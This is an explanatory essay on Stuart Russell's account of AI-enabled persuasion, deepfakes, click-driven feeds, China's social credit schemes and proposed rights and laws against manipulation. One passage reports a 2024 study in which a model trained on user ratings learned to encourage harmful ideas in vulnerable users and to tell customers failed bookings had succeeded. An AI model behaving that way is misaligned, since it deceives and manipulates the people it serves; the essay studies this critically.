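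The effect extended to donations. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 per cent of the bonus and the AI by 21.3 per cent. Participants were giving up real money, but at most £1, so the result is only weak evidence of how people would behave with more at stake.

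Most of the change in opinion faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. The 2026 researchers contacted their participants again after a median of ten months. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared in under five months. Hackenburg and colleagues think that a lasting influence may depend on how often people talk to AI, but it is still unknown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

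A conversation with a model is also cheap enough to repeat. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, probably more than usual for the job, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £33 in pay. An AI conversation of six replies uses roughly 12,000 tokens, including everything the model has to reread at each turn. Even at $50 per million tokens, several hundred times the price assumed for the surveillance calculation, that costs about 60 cents. This kind of persuasion now needs little human labour, so the main limit is people's attention. Participants in both sets of experiments were paid to take part. Few people would otherwise choose to spend a quarter of an hour arguing about policy with a stranger's chatbot, and those who would may already have firm opinions.

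### Deepfakes and bot armies

The third method Russell describes is fabricating what people see. Deepfakes are realistic recordings of people saying or doing things they never said or did. Russell expected (pp. 105–106) that making one would soon take little more than a written description, so that almost anyone could produce phone footage of a senator accepting a bribe from a drug dealer. He says such content can create "unshakeable beliefs in things that never happened". AI can also generate millions of false identities, or bot armies, which post billions of comments and recommendations a day and drown out what real people say.

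In a 2020 review of Russell's book on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander argued that fears about deepfakes were exaggerated. Deepfakes had existed for a couple of years, he wrote, and had done nothing worse than let some teenagers make pornography. He could not see why a forged video should be more dangerous than a forged photograph or document. Commentators had warned that a fake video of the president ordering a nuclear strike might start a war, but Alexander replied that a forged memo could give the same order, and nobody expected commanders to obey one.

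He has a good point about the memo. Forging a document has always been easy, and commanders prevent a war by checking their orders. The evidence Russell gives for unshakeable beliefs doesn't depend on AI either. His endnote (pp. 308–309) cites a television programme by Derren Brown, a British illusionist, in which a production team convinced one person, without any deepfakes, that meteors were destroying the world.

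A good forgery used to take a production team, and nobody would go to that trouble to target most people. Senators were already worth the expense, and they have staff and journalists to expose a fake. Cheap forgery therefore changes most for private people, such as teenagers at school, who have no press office. This fits the one harm that Alexander mentions, fake pornography. He treats it as trivial, but the people whose faces appear in it have good reason to disagree. Russell suggests penalties for making fictitious recordings of real people (p. 109).

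The case for worrying about bots is stronger, because many fakes together can mislead people even if no single one is especially convincing. Russell's example is online shops such as eBay, Taobao and Amazon, which rely on ratings to help strangers trust each other. If a seller has 50 genuine reviews averaging three stars, 100 fake five-star reviews raise the average to 4.3. The same approach works in a political discussion, where readers judge what most people think partly by how many seem to think it.

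Early bots could post but not argue, and the 2026 experiments suggest how much has changed. The slowed-down AI is a good model of a bot pretending to be a person, because it wrote short messages at human speed and participants rated it as noticeably more human than the fast version. It matched debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. An organisation could never have hired a thousand people of that ability to argue its case online, but it could now run a thousand copies of a model. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. They also note that platforms can limit this by verifying who holds an account.

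For text, Alexander's comparison with ordinary lying has not held up well. A person who wants to deceive in writing has to think of something to say and type it. AI removes that limit and is also better at the job. There is much less evidence for Russell's fear of video. The persuasion experiments used only text, so they don't show that a fake recording would shift opinions any more than a fake photograph does. They also suggest that "unshakeable" is too strong, since the beliefs that the models changed had mostly returned to their earlier state within a year.

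### Do feeds make people more predictable?

Russell claims that feeds rewarded for clicks make their users more predictable (pp. 8–9), which can happen without anyone trying to deceive them. The feedback process is the same one he describes for tailored messages, but the goal is the company's revenue, and nobody chooses which opinion users are led towards.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that a user clicks on half of the familiar news stories she sees but only 30 per cent of the provocative ones. Each provocative story she sees raises her chance of clicking on the next by one percentage point, up to 90 per cent. A system that shows her whatever she is most likely to click on now will always choose familiar news and get about 500 clicks from 1,000 stories. A system that takes future clicks into account will show her provocative stories from the start. It will get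 about two fewer clicks over the first 20 stories but about 880 from the full 1,000. The system can learn to do this without understanding politics or what a person is.

Russell's claim on page 8 applies to certain systems, a limit he mentions only in an endnote (p. 299). He accepts that a simple algorithm that learns from examples which items people click on may not change its users in this way. He says reinforcement learning will, if the system keeps track of the user's state or history. A simple algorithm may also do so inside a company that runs A/B tests, which means trying two versions on different groups of users and keeping the better one. If one version happens to change its users' tastes so that they click more, the company will keep it without anyone having planned the change. Whether the claim applies to a particular platform therefore depends on how its engineers built the feed.

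Users can also be predictable without being extreme. Someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but worth nothing to the company. The company gains only if the user reliably clicks on something, which might be football or cat videos. Russell concedes that committed centrists may also have articles they reliably click on, though he finds it hard to imagine what these are.

Researchers have shown in simulation that this kind of training can lead a system to manipulate people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they adjusted the model towards the replies that had earned a thumbs-up. The model had already been through safety training and behaved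 well at the start in nearly every setting.

Within a few rounds, the model learned to behave harmfully. It encouraged drug use or violence when users wanted that support and would reward the model for it. When a booking system failed, it told customers that their tickets were booked, because customers disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see that one had occurred. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip. In another version, the researchers made only 2 per cent of users vulnerable, with backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage their harmful ideas, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

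The usual precautions did not reliably prevent this. Adding safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad advice, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would do the same. It does show that if some would, a model trained this way can learn to identify them. Williams and colleagues point out that recommendation systems also learn from their users' responses and have similar incentives to please them.

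The result for the vulnerable 2 per cent suggests that studies of average effects could miss harm concentrated in a few people, even though a small number of radicalised people can do a lot of damage. If a feed moved 2 per cent of its users by 20 points towards an extreme and left everyone else alone, the average would move by 0.4 points, well within the 2026 persuasion experiments' margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. The same problem may apply to the studies Alexander cited when he doubted that social media was radicalising people. One found no increase in support for right-wing populism from social media use, and others found that YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalise viewers and might do the opposite. He warned that correlations are poor evidence and had heard that YouTube's older algorithms were much worse.

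The fact that this could happen isn't evidence that it has. The persuasion experiments don't show whether it has either, because they test one conversation with a chatbot, while a feed shows people many short items over years. An experiment that changed some people's feeds for a few weeks could detect a quick change of opinion but would miss a slow one. It would also miss changes that reach people indirectly, for example through politicians who have learned what the feed promotes.

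Alexander worried that claims like this would eventually cost researchers their credibility. He imagined people in 2040 saying that AI scientists had once panicked about deepfakes and asking why anyone should believe them about superintelligence, though he admitted that society rarely punishes anyone for having been wrong. His criticism that only a careful reader would notice that Russell appreciates most of the objections still seems right about feeds. Russell states their political consequences as fact in the first chapter and acknowledges that some algorithms may not have this effect only in the endnotes, nearly 300 pages later.

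## What goes wrong when a state rewards and punishes everyday behaviour?

In the last method of control in chapter 4 (pp. 106–107), a government observes what each person does, rewards the behaviour it wants and punishes the rest. Unlike tailored messages and feeds, this method doesn't depend on changing what people believe. Russell says that such a system treats people as reinforcement learning algorithms and trains them to pursue an objective set by the state.

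Russell imagines how an official might argue for rewarding and punishing everyday behaviour, and thinks the argument will especially tempt governments with a "top-down, engineering mind-set". Unlike a blackmailer, the official means well and wants a country of well-behaved patriots who all help it to advance. The official argues that because machines can now record how each citizen acts, what they think and how much they contribute, the state can improve life for everybody by monitoring people and rewarding or punishing them for what it finds. Russell replies that intrusive monitoring makes people miserable and takes the meaning out of kindness, that people will learn to score well instead of behaving well, and that a single standard of virtue ignores the different ways people contribute.

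### How close is China's social credit system?

Russell names no country on these pages, but many readers will think of China's social credit system, which the government launched in 2014. Adam Knight, a researcher at Leiden University, argues in his dissertation *Trust is good, control is better* that the system was a response to a perceived moral crisis across Chinese society. Russell's official reasons in much the same way.

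China's social credit system is a collection of separate schemes, with no national score for individuals. Stanford's China research centre (SCCEI) sorts the schemes into four types in *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System*, its summary of a 2024 study by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas. The types are blacklists for serious violations of the law, a government register of financial credit, commercial scores from technology companies, and city schemes that reward and punish behaviour. Only the city schemes resemble what Russell describes, and SCCEI counts them in 19 of about 330 cities. *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China* (Chen and Grossklags, 2025) counts 56 schemes that score individuals, but it includes smaller county-level cities and some schemes with no clear scoring method, which probably explains much of the difference.

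*China's social credit score*, by the German China-research institute MERICS, describes the social credit system as fragmented, barely digitalised and mainly about businesses. Knight told The Wire China (2023) that China had entered a "post-social credit era", in which many cities had altered or shut down their schemes and Beijing had issued several documents to restrain overzealous local officials. The central government is still building the system, but a plan reported in Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) concerns companies.

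The closest match to Russell's description is a city of about a million people in north-east China, which the 2024 study calls "Meritown". Every adult starts with 1,000 points. The city's 2019 regulation has 124 rules that add points and 265 that deduct them, and it sorts residents into eight classes from AAA to D. The top class gets benefits such as cheaper heating, while the bottom class faces police monitoring. Traffic police and banks supply some of the data, and neighbourhood and village staff report everyday matters such as how people dispose of their rubbish.

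Russell's official assumes that technology can do the measuring, but in some places people have done it by hand. South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China’s social credit system* follows Yang Qiuyun, who walked around a village in Rongcheng, in Shandong Province, writing down her neighbours' good deeds with pen and paper. Every month she added up the points on an old calculator. The work took so much time that she had stopped farming. Chen and Grossklags say that the authorities increasingly use AI and facial recognition. A cheap language model could certainly do Yang's sums and paperwork, but someone would still have to notice the good deeds, such as a neighbour mending the playground.

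### Does scoring destroy kindness?

Russell says that if a state rewarded and punished everyday behaviour, visiting a sick friend in hospital would mean no more than stopping at a red light. A visit normally takes an afternoon and earns the visitor nothing, so it shows the friend that the visitor cares. Once visits earn points, people who don't care have a reason to come too. The friend then can't tell which visitors care, and those who do can no longer show it by visiting.

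This can happen only if the state counts the visit. An official in Rongcheng stressed, in a news report included in a hearing record (U.S. House of Representatives, 2018), that anything affecting a resident's points needed official evidence. A city-level award, such as one for a heroic act, was worth 30 points. A visit to a sick friend produces no such evidence, so it would presumably have earned nothing and remained an act of kindness. Crude measurement therefore protects private life to some extent, and better surveillance would remove that protection.

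Officials told a researcher for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, that volunteering and donating blood could raise a person's score in some cities. But many countries give honours or tax relief for generosity without making people assume that every donor is a cynic. Russell's claim that "every act of kindness" would become score-seeking is too strong for a scheme that counts a few public acts, though more plausible for one that counts nearly everything.

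There is little evidence on whether people in such schemes are miserable. The review *Global AI Ethics* (2019) reports that the Chinese public generally saw the social credit system as good for society. This is weak evidence against Russell, because people can approve of a system that hardly affects them. Few of the people whom the South China Morning Post asked in central Rongcheng had heard of the scheme or their own score, although the city had been promoting it for seven years. We can't learn from their answers how it feels to live under constant monitoring.

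### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the principle that once a measure becomes a target, people optimise the measure instead of what it stood for. Russell's endnote (p. 309) gives the example of American college rankings. Better professors may once have tended to earn more, so *US News & World Report* used salaries as a measure of faculty quality. Universities then raised salaries to compete in the rankings, so pay stopped being a good sign of quality, and students paid for the increases.

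He compares this to the flaw in the standard model, since the state assumes that the objective it has written down is the one it really wants. An invented example shows how a score can rise while behaviour gets worse. Suppose that a woman has ten spare hours a week. An hour with a sick neighbour does three units of good and earns no points, while an hour at an official litter-pick does one unit of good and earns one point. Left to herself, she spends six hours with the neighbour and four picking up litter, which does

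6 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 22 units of good

and would earn 4 points. Once points matter, she spends one hour with the neighbour and nine picking up litter. She now earns 9 points but does only 1 × 3 + 9 × 1 = 12 units of good. An official who looks only at the scores will think that the scheme has made her a better citizen.

Real point systems have similar gaps. In Meritown, 300 hours of volunteering earns 50 points, exactly what a resident loses for abusing a family member. Public servants there must earn extra points every year to stay eligible for promotion, and since 2020 only volunteering has earned them, so their hours reflect career incentives as much as generosity. In Yang's village, a man who spent eight hours putting up a basketball hoop got two points, while another who gave a television worth 3,000 yuan (about $445) got 30. At that rate the television was worth 120 hours of work, so the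 easiest way for a rich villager to look virtuous was to buy something to donate.

Chen and Grossklags suggest that rigid and fairly transparent technology makes the system harder to game, but they mention this only in passing and don't test it. Automation may well make it harder to improve a score by doing an official a favour. But clear rules also make it easier to work out which good deeds are worth doing for the points. A city can hide how much each deed counts, as all the cities Chen and Grossklags sampled do, but then residents don't know which behaviour the state is trying to encourage.

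### One standard for everyone

Russell's remaining objection is that a successful society may need many kinds of people, each contributing in their own way. Research on Longshan, a city in northern China, gives this some support. *Moral Digital Governance on the Ground*, an August 2026 conference paper, draws on 2.36 million participation records from the city's scheme between 2019 and 2023 and interviews with 135 people. The most active and highest-scoring group were the *dama* (older women), who had plenty of free time and good connections with the people running the scheme. Some retired or freelance sanitation and maintenance workers had also taken part several times but scored close to zero, which the paper attributes mainly to their lack of connections.

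People who had kept the neighbourhood clean for a living came near the bottom of a scale meant to measure civic virtue. These results show that the score left out some people's contributions from the start. They don't show whether anyone stopped doing unrewarded good deeds to chase points, as Goodhart's law would predict. Meritown's rules are also uneven. Rural residents are the target of 28 per cent of the penalties and 6 per cent of the chances to earn rewards, while city residents are the target of 12 per cent of the penalties and 48 per cent of the chances to earn rewards.

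Russell's objection doesn't apply to every uniform rule, since every country has laws that bind everyone. Existing laws and regulations cover about two-thirds of the offences on Meritown's list. His argument is stronger against the rest of the list, and against adding everything up to rank people from AAA to D.

### What if the ruler only wants obedience?

All three objections apply only if the government wants its citizens to be happy, good or different from one another. A ruler who wants only outward obedience can ignore them. Goodhart's law causes trouble when a measure stands in for something else, as points do for virtue. If the state wants only to stop public complaints, it can count them, and the measure is then almost the same as the goal.

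Meritown's rules suggest that its officials have aims of this kind. Seventy-one severe offences immediately lower a resident's class, and political offences are the largest group, at 25 per cent. Two-thirds of the political offences involve petitioning the local government, which is legal, though local officials often discourage it. If residents stop petitioning as a result, the scheme has done what those officials wanted, even if it has not improved anyone's character.

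Obedience of this kind also creates problems for the ruler. The number of petitions falls whether officials solve people's problems or frighten them into silence, so leaders in the capital may learn less about what is going wrong. The central government also scores cities, partly on how well they run their credit schemes, which gives local officials their own reason to produce good numbers. And people who obey in public may be angry in private, as in East Germany, where outward obedience was widespread until the autumn of 1989. A ruler worried about this would want to know what people say at home, and automated reading of private messages would help.

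So far, though, points seem to have mattered less for political control in China than more direct methods of control. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* reports that more invasive security programmes had advanced rapidly, with far fewer restrictions than social credit. This fits the evidence that police facial recognition reduced protest. Russell's objections give a well-meaning official good reasons to abandon a points system, but they would not stop a bad actor.

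### Is it ever right to engineer what people want?

A points scheme has to keep rewarding people for good behaviour. A government could avoid this by changing what people want, which Russell calls preference engineering (chapter 9, pp. 241–245). He says that changing preferences can't be ruled out altogether, because every experience changes them a little and useful machines will too. But he sees two difficulties. It isn't clear whether a decision should follow the preferences a person has now or those they will have after the change. And someone who prefers A to B has no obvious reason to undergo an experience that will make them prefer B, since they would then choose the option they currently like less.

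Russell suggests that machines learn which ways of changing preferences people find acceptable. Some people think they would end up with better preferences after travelling widely or joining a community that explores many moral traditions. Russell calls such processes preference-neutral, because nobody expects them to push a person in any particular direction. He then considers social and educational reforms that make people more altruistic and less sadistic, proud and envious, and asks whether machines should help. He finds the idea tempting, but warns of the risks on a global scale and says that we should proceed with "extreme caution" (p. 245).

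Ten pages later Russell seems to need it. Once machines can run civilisation, people will have less reason to spend years acquiring knowledge and skills. He describes this as a tragedy of the commons (p. 255), because one person who doesn't bother to learn hardly matters, but if nobody bothers, humanity loses its ability to look after itself. He wants a cultural movement towards autonomy and ability, which he compares to ancient Sparta's military ethos. He says this would mean "human preference engineering on a global scale" (p. 256), and that we might need superintelligent machines to help.

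Russell doesn't explain how this fits with his earlier warning. He wants to preserve people's ability to run their own lives, whereas the official in chapter 4 wants them to serve the state's goals. But the official also thinks that everyone will be better off. Russell criticises nudges, small changes in how people's choices are presented, because each one assumes a particular idea of a better life (p. 244). Valuing autonomy assumes one too, and some people would rather let machines take care of things. A campaign to change their minds pushes them towards particular preferences, so it can't be preference-neutral in his sense.

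Consent is a better way to separate the two cases. On page 243, Russell says that if Harriet wishes she wanted less cake, she already has a preference for eating less of it and needs help acting on it. Many people may feel the same about depending on machines. They might gladly learn difficult skills if others did too, and could vote for schools that teach them. That would solve the commons problem by agreement, without anyone engineering their preferences. But Russell expects that "myopic, lazy humans" may overrule machines that advise them to stay in control, so he seems to have in mind people who don't agree. Asking them afterwards wouldn't settle the matter, because someone whose preferences have been successfully changed will approve of the result.

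It also matters who decides and whether anyone can undo the decision. Chinese cities tried different schemes, so Beijing could curb the worst while others carried on. A single programme for the whole world would leave no comparison group, and people who disliked it would have nowhere to go. Using machines to help adds another difficulty, because Russell says a machine might change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy (p. 243). He would presumably want machines that respect what people want now. But if many people now want to be looked after, a machine that respects their wishes has no mandate to change them.

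## Can people be given a right not to be deceived or manipulated?

Russell proposes a right to "mental security", meaning a right to live in a largely true information environment (pp. 107–110), to protect people from anyone who tries to control them by changing what they believe. He argues for it by analogy with physical security. Civilisation has gradually made people physically safer, so most of us can go about our lives without constant fear of injury or death, and Article 3 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to "life, liberty and security of person". Russell finds no matching right for the mind, although we tend to believe our own eyes and ears and to trust what family, friends, teachers and some of the media tell us. Even people who expect politicians to bend the truth struggle to believe how brazenly some of them lie.

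The Declaration comes closest to such a right in Article 18, on freedom of thought, and Article 19, on freedom of opinion and expression. Russell points out that people form their thoughts partly from the information around them, and that Article 19 gives everyone the right to "impart information and ideas through any media and regardless of frontiers". He concludes that anyone in the world has the right to give you false information. Democracies have mostly been unwilling to prevent this because they fear, justifiably in his view, government control of speech. Some are constitutionally unable to. In 2012, for example, the US Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about having won military medals. Russell thinks democracies have naively trusted that the truth will win in the end.

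Russell's quotation from Article 19 omits words that help his case, which protect the freedom "to hold opinions without interference" and the right to seek and receive information. Article 29 allows laws to limit people's rights to protect the rights of others, which is why laws against fraud and defamation are compatible with the Declaration. The Declaration therefore does not give anyone a general licence to lie, but Russell is right that it does not require anyone to keep public information mostly true.

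The analogy with physical security has limits. An assault has an attacker and usually an injury, and a court can establish both without taking sides in politics. Russell's right covers a person's whole information environment, so a million slightly misleading posts could violate it even if no single author had done much wrong. That makes it more like a right to clean air, except that inspectors can measure soot and there is no agreed way to measure how false a public debate is. Somebody would have to decide which claims are false, and a government with that power could use it against true claims.

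### Freedom of thought

Human rights lawyers have approached the same problem through freedom of thought. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that made much of the Declaration binding, lets governments restrict speech under certain conditions, but not thought. In a 2021 report to the UN General Assembly, Ahmed Shaheed, then the special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, divided freedom of thought into four parts. Nobody should have to reveal their thoughts, be punished for them or have them impermissibly altered, and states should foster an environment in which people can think freely.

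The ban on altering thoughts covers much of what Russell fears, and the duty to foster a suitable environment comes close to mental security. But freedom of thought and mental security can conflict. Someone who reads widely and concludes that the moon landings were fake has exercised freedom of thought, but under a right to mental security, that belief is a sign that something has gone wrong. Mental security also gives little protection against manipulation that uses true statements. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, models were most persuasive when they supplied many facts. A chatbot that mentioned only the accurate facts favouring one party would steer how its users vote while leaving their information largely true.

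Freedom of thought has its own difficulty in the word "impermissibly". Teachers and advertisements change what people think, so someone has to decide where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, which courts have rarely had to do. But the right has an important advantage for anyone worried about censorship, because it limits what governments and companies may do to people, and no official has to rule on what is true. Russell seems to share this worry, since most of his remedies either help people judge sources or regulate particular kinds of conduct.

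### Why trust can collapse

For now, Russell expects commercial and volunteer efforts to provide most of the protection. Sites such as factcheck.org and Snopes check claims, though other so-called fact-checkers present lies as truth. When he wrote, Google and Facebook were experimenting with flagging false content, showing it to fewer people and directing users to verified sources. He says all of these efforts depend on circular reputation systems, in which we trust a source because other sources we trust say it is trustworthy. If enough false information enters such a system, people can stop trusting reliable sources and start trusting unreliable ones. He thinks this was happening to CNN and Fox News in the United States, and quotes the technologist Aviv Ovadya, who called the danger an "infopocalypse".

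A small calculation shows why numbers can mislead. Suppose that ten independent sources, each right 60 per cent of the time, report that a bridge has collapsed, and that you thought beforehand that this was as likely as not. Each report multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, so all ten raise them to

1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1.

If one person runs all ten accounts and posts the same story on each, the correct odds are only 1.5 to 1. A reader who can't see that the accounts have one owner will be almost certain the story is true, based on a single unreliable witness. The accounts can also recommend one another, which makes each look more trustworthy next time.

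Russell proposes adding sources as close as possible to "ground truth", meaning facts beyond reasonable dispute. He says one fact that is certainly true can discredit any number of sources that contradict it. A live camera on the bridge would show that it was still standing and that all ten accounts were unreliable. This works only when liars contradict something that people can check. A careful propagandist can be accurate about bridges and football scores, build a good reputation, and then lie about a secret meeting that had no camera.

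### Notaries and fact-checkers

Russell uses the notary as his model for a source of ground truth. In many countries, notaries protect the integrity of legal and property records. They usually have no stake in the transaction, and governments or professional societies license them. The Scriveners' Company has done this work in the City of London since 1373, which Russell takes as a sign that the role is stable. He hopes that fact-checkers will develop similar standards, qualifications and licences.

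Notaries have a much easier job than fact-checkers because they mostly confirm who signed a document and when, and seldom whether everything in it is true. Their methods would work better for establishing where a video came from than for judging whether a government's policy caused a rise in crime.

The closest thing to Russell's licensed profession was a programme that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched in 2016. LatamChequea, a network of 47 Latin American fact-checking organisations, described it in a statement in la diaria's *LatamChequea pide a Meta que no reemplace la verificación independiente*. Organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network rated posts, and Meta decided whether to show a post to fewer people, add context or warn those who had shared it. Meta did not delete posts because of a bad rating. This arrangement avoided a Ministry of Truth,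 but it made the profession dependent on one customer, because Meta paid dozens of these organisations for their work.

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced he would end the programme, starting in the United States. According to Boursorama's *Meta teste les notes des internautes en Amérique latine* (2026), he said it had produced too many errors and too much censorship. Its replacement was Community Notes, modelled on a system at X (formerly Twitter), in which users write short notes on misleading posts and other users rate them. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

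The Community Notes method is an ingenious answer to the question of who certifies the certifiers. Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. All the left-leaning raters like the first note and none of the others do, so it gets 80 per cent approval. The second gets 75 per cent approval from each group. A simple vote would favour the first note, but Community Notes favours the second. A bot army would therefore have to build up convincing accounts on both sides before it could push a note through. But a true note may never appear if one side refuses to accept it.

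The system also reaches few false posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, reported that on Instagram it covered just 3 per cent of the posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. Posts debunked by a single site may not be typical, and Meta says that Community Notes now produces more notes than the fact-checkers did, often faster. For the United States, Geekweek's *Nowy plan Mety wywołał oburzenie ekspertów. Użytkownicy ocenią, co jest prawdą* reports more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 200 million views of notes in July 2026. But these figures measure activity, and LatamChequea says that Meta has published no evidence that the notes work there.

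Community Notes also has the circularity that worried Russell. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its content decisions, found that contributors cite professional fact-checkers more than almost any other kind of source. It warned that contributors would have fewer reliable sources if Meta reduced its support for fact-checkers. In September 2026 Meta nevertheless began testing the system in 16 Latin American countries. Users there can't see the notes yet, but Meta said it would gradually phase out professional fact-checking if the system worked well. The Board asked Meta not to, according to Geo News' *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

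### Do people want the truth?

Russell is hopeful partly because "almost no one actively wants, knowingly, to be lied to" (p. 109), so he expects people of all political views to adopt tools that help them tell truth from lies. He also says that nobody wants a reputation for lying, least of all news outlets, which gives them a reason to join industry associations and follow codes of conduct. Platforms could then let users choose to see only sources that follow the codes and accept outside fact-checking.

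Much depends on the word "knowingly". Russell concedes that parents don't always check whether praise for their children is sincere, and voters may be just as incurious about news that flatters their party. People who hate being lied to can also choose a dishonest source because they think the other side's sources are the dishonest ones. An outlet can then keep its own audience's trust while everyone else considers it dishonest.

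Codes of conduct also bind only those who want to follow them. Technology companies signed a European code against disinformation in 2018, but X left it in 2023. The EU has since made the code part of how it supervises large platforms under the Digital Services Act. This gives companies more reason to follow it, though signing is still voluntary. X users can't choose to see only sources that follow a code unless the company offers that option.

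### Making lies expensive

Russell's other way to protect reputation systems is to make false information cost something. Some hotel websites accept reviews only from people who have booked and paid for a room, and he says their ratings are far less biased. His endnote (p. 309) cites a 2014 study by Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier, who compared reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, where only customers could post, and on TripAdvisor, where anyone could. They expected small independent hotels to gain most from fake reviews. On TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, these hotels had more positive reviews and their neighbours had more negative ones.

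Allowing only paying guests to post reviews discourages sabotage much more than self-praise. If a room costs $150, a rival who wants to post 100 bad reviews must spend $15,000. A hotel that praises itself pays most of that money to itself. If the website takes a 15 per cent commission, 100 glowing reviews cost the hotel $2,250, plus whatever it could have earned from the rooms.

It is also hard to extend to politics, because people can have political opinions without buying anything. A website could charge for each post, but the fee would silence poor people before it deterred a government's propaganda department. Verifying who owns an account is a gentler deterrent. Meta requires people who write Community Notes in its Latin American test to be adults, to have had an account for at least six months without breaking its rules, and to verify a phone number or turn on two-step login. These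 requirements inconvenience somebody who wants a million accounts much more than somebody who wants one.

Fines are the more controversial way to raise the cost. Russell's example is Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, which he says required platforms to remove hate speech and fake news. He mentions criticism that it was unworkable and undemocratic, and objects that it punished the platform but not the person who posted the lie. This account is a little misleading, because the law covered only content that was already a crime under listed sections of the German criminal code, such as incitement and defamation, so the person who posted it could already be prosecuted. The law usually did not cover ordinary falsehoods about vaccines or migration.

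The stronger criticism was that the German law encouraged platforms to delete content when in doubt, because they risked a fine of up to €50 million for systematically failing to deal with complaints but none for removing something lawful. In 2024 the Digital Services Act replaced most of it. The Act requires platforms to act on reports of illegal content, explain their removals and let users challenge them, and it makes the largest platforms assess risks such as harm to elections. It does not make false information illegal in itself, so Europe has moved further from the kind of penalty for lying that Russell was considering.

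### Fake recordings of real people

Russell is more confident about penalties for fabricated audio and video (p. 109). Many countries and US states make it illegal to record a phone call without permission, so he thinks it should at least be possible to punish people who fabricate recordings. Phone-recording laws show that lawmakers can protect people from recordings without judging everything they say. But a general ban on fabricated recordings would also cover satire and historical drama, which often show real people doing things they never did.

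Lawmakers have mostly restricted only sexual images, where such exceptions matter least. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Digital-rights groups objected that platforms would delete lawful material to be safe, much as critics of the German law had.

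Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, as well as systems that make child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban can prevent an image from being made, whereas the American law mainly helps after someone has published it.

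An international scandal over Grok, the chatbot on X, prompted the European ban. Users had made fake pictures of real people, including one of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. The new wording, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), refers to "intimate parts" and "sexually explicit activities", so it may not cover the picture of Busch, depending on how regulators read it.

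Enforcement started slowly. Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still available on the first day, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarises a Politico report. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed a regulator 15 months after the deadline. But the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta that day what they were doing to keep such apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks.

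None of these laws would deal with Russell's example of a fake video of a senator taking a bribe. The senator could sue for defamation, but probably not before an election. The AI Act requires companies to add a machine-readable mark to what their AI systems generate, and from 2 December this also applies to systems on sale before August 2026. The mark would help a platform identify a fake made with a law-abiding company's product. But a forger could use a model that doesn't add the mark, or try to remove it, so a missing mark would not prove that a video is genuine. It might work better for cameras and news organisations to certify genuine recordings, as a notary would, so that viewers learn to doubt the rest.

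### Designs that manipulate

In chapter 10, Russell predicts that governments will regulate how software treats its users and will prohibit "designs that, say, consistently manipulate preferences or produce addictive behavior" (p. 252). Such a rule would cover a feed or chatbot that influences people without telling them anything false, a case that his right to mental security does not clearly cover.

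Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if this seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in harmful ways.

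Each of these conditions narrows the ban. A chatbot that moves thousands of voters by a few points may not cause significant harm to any of them, and an accurate argument isn't a deceptive technique. It is also hard to show in any single case that people would have decided differently. The companies' own A/B tests might help a regulator here, because they show how many people did something under one version of a product that they would not have done under the other.

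On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would apply to any business with an online interface and ban designs that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The Commission could add to a list of banned designs and fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken a position on the proposal.

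The proposal protects people as consumers. It counts continuing to use a service as a consumer decision, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). So it could apply to a design that tricks people into scrolling for another hour, but probably not to one that gradually changes their politics.

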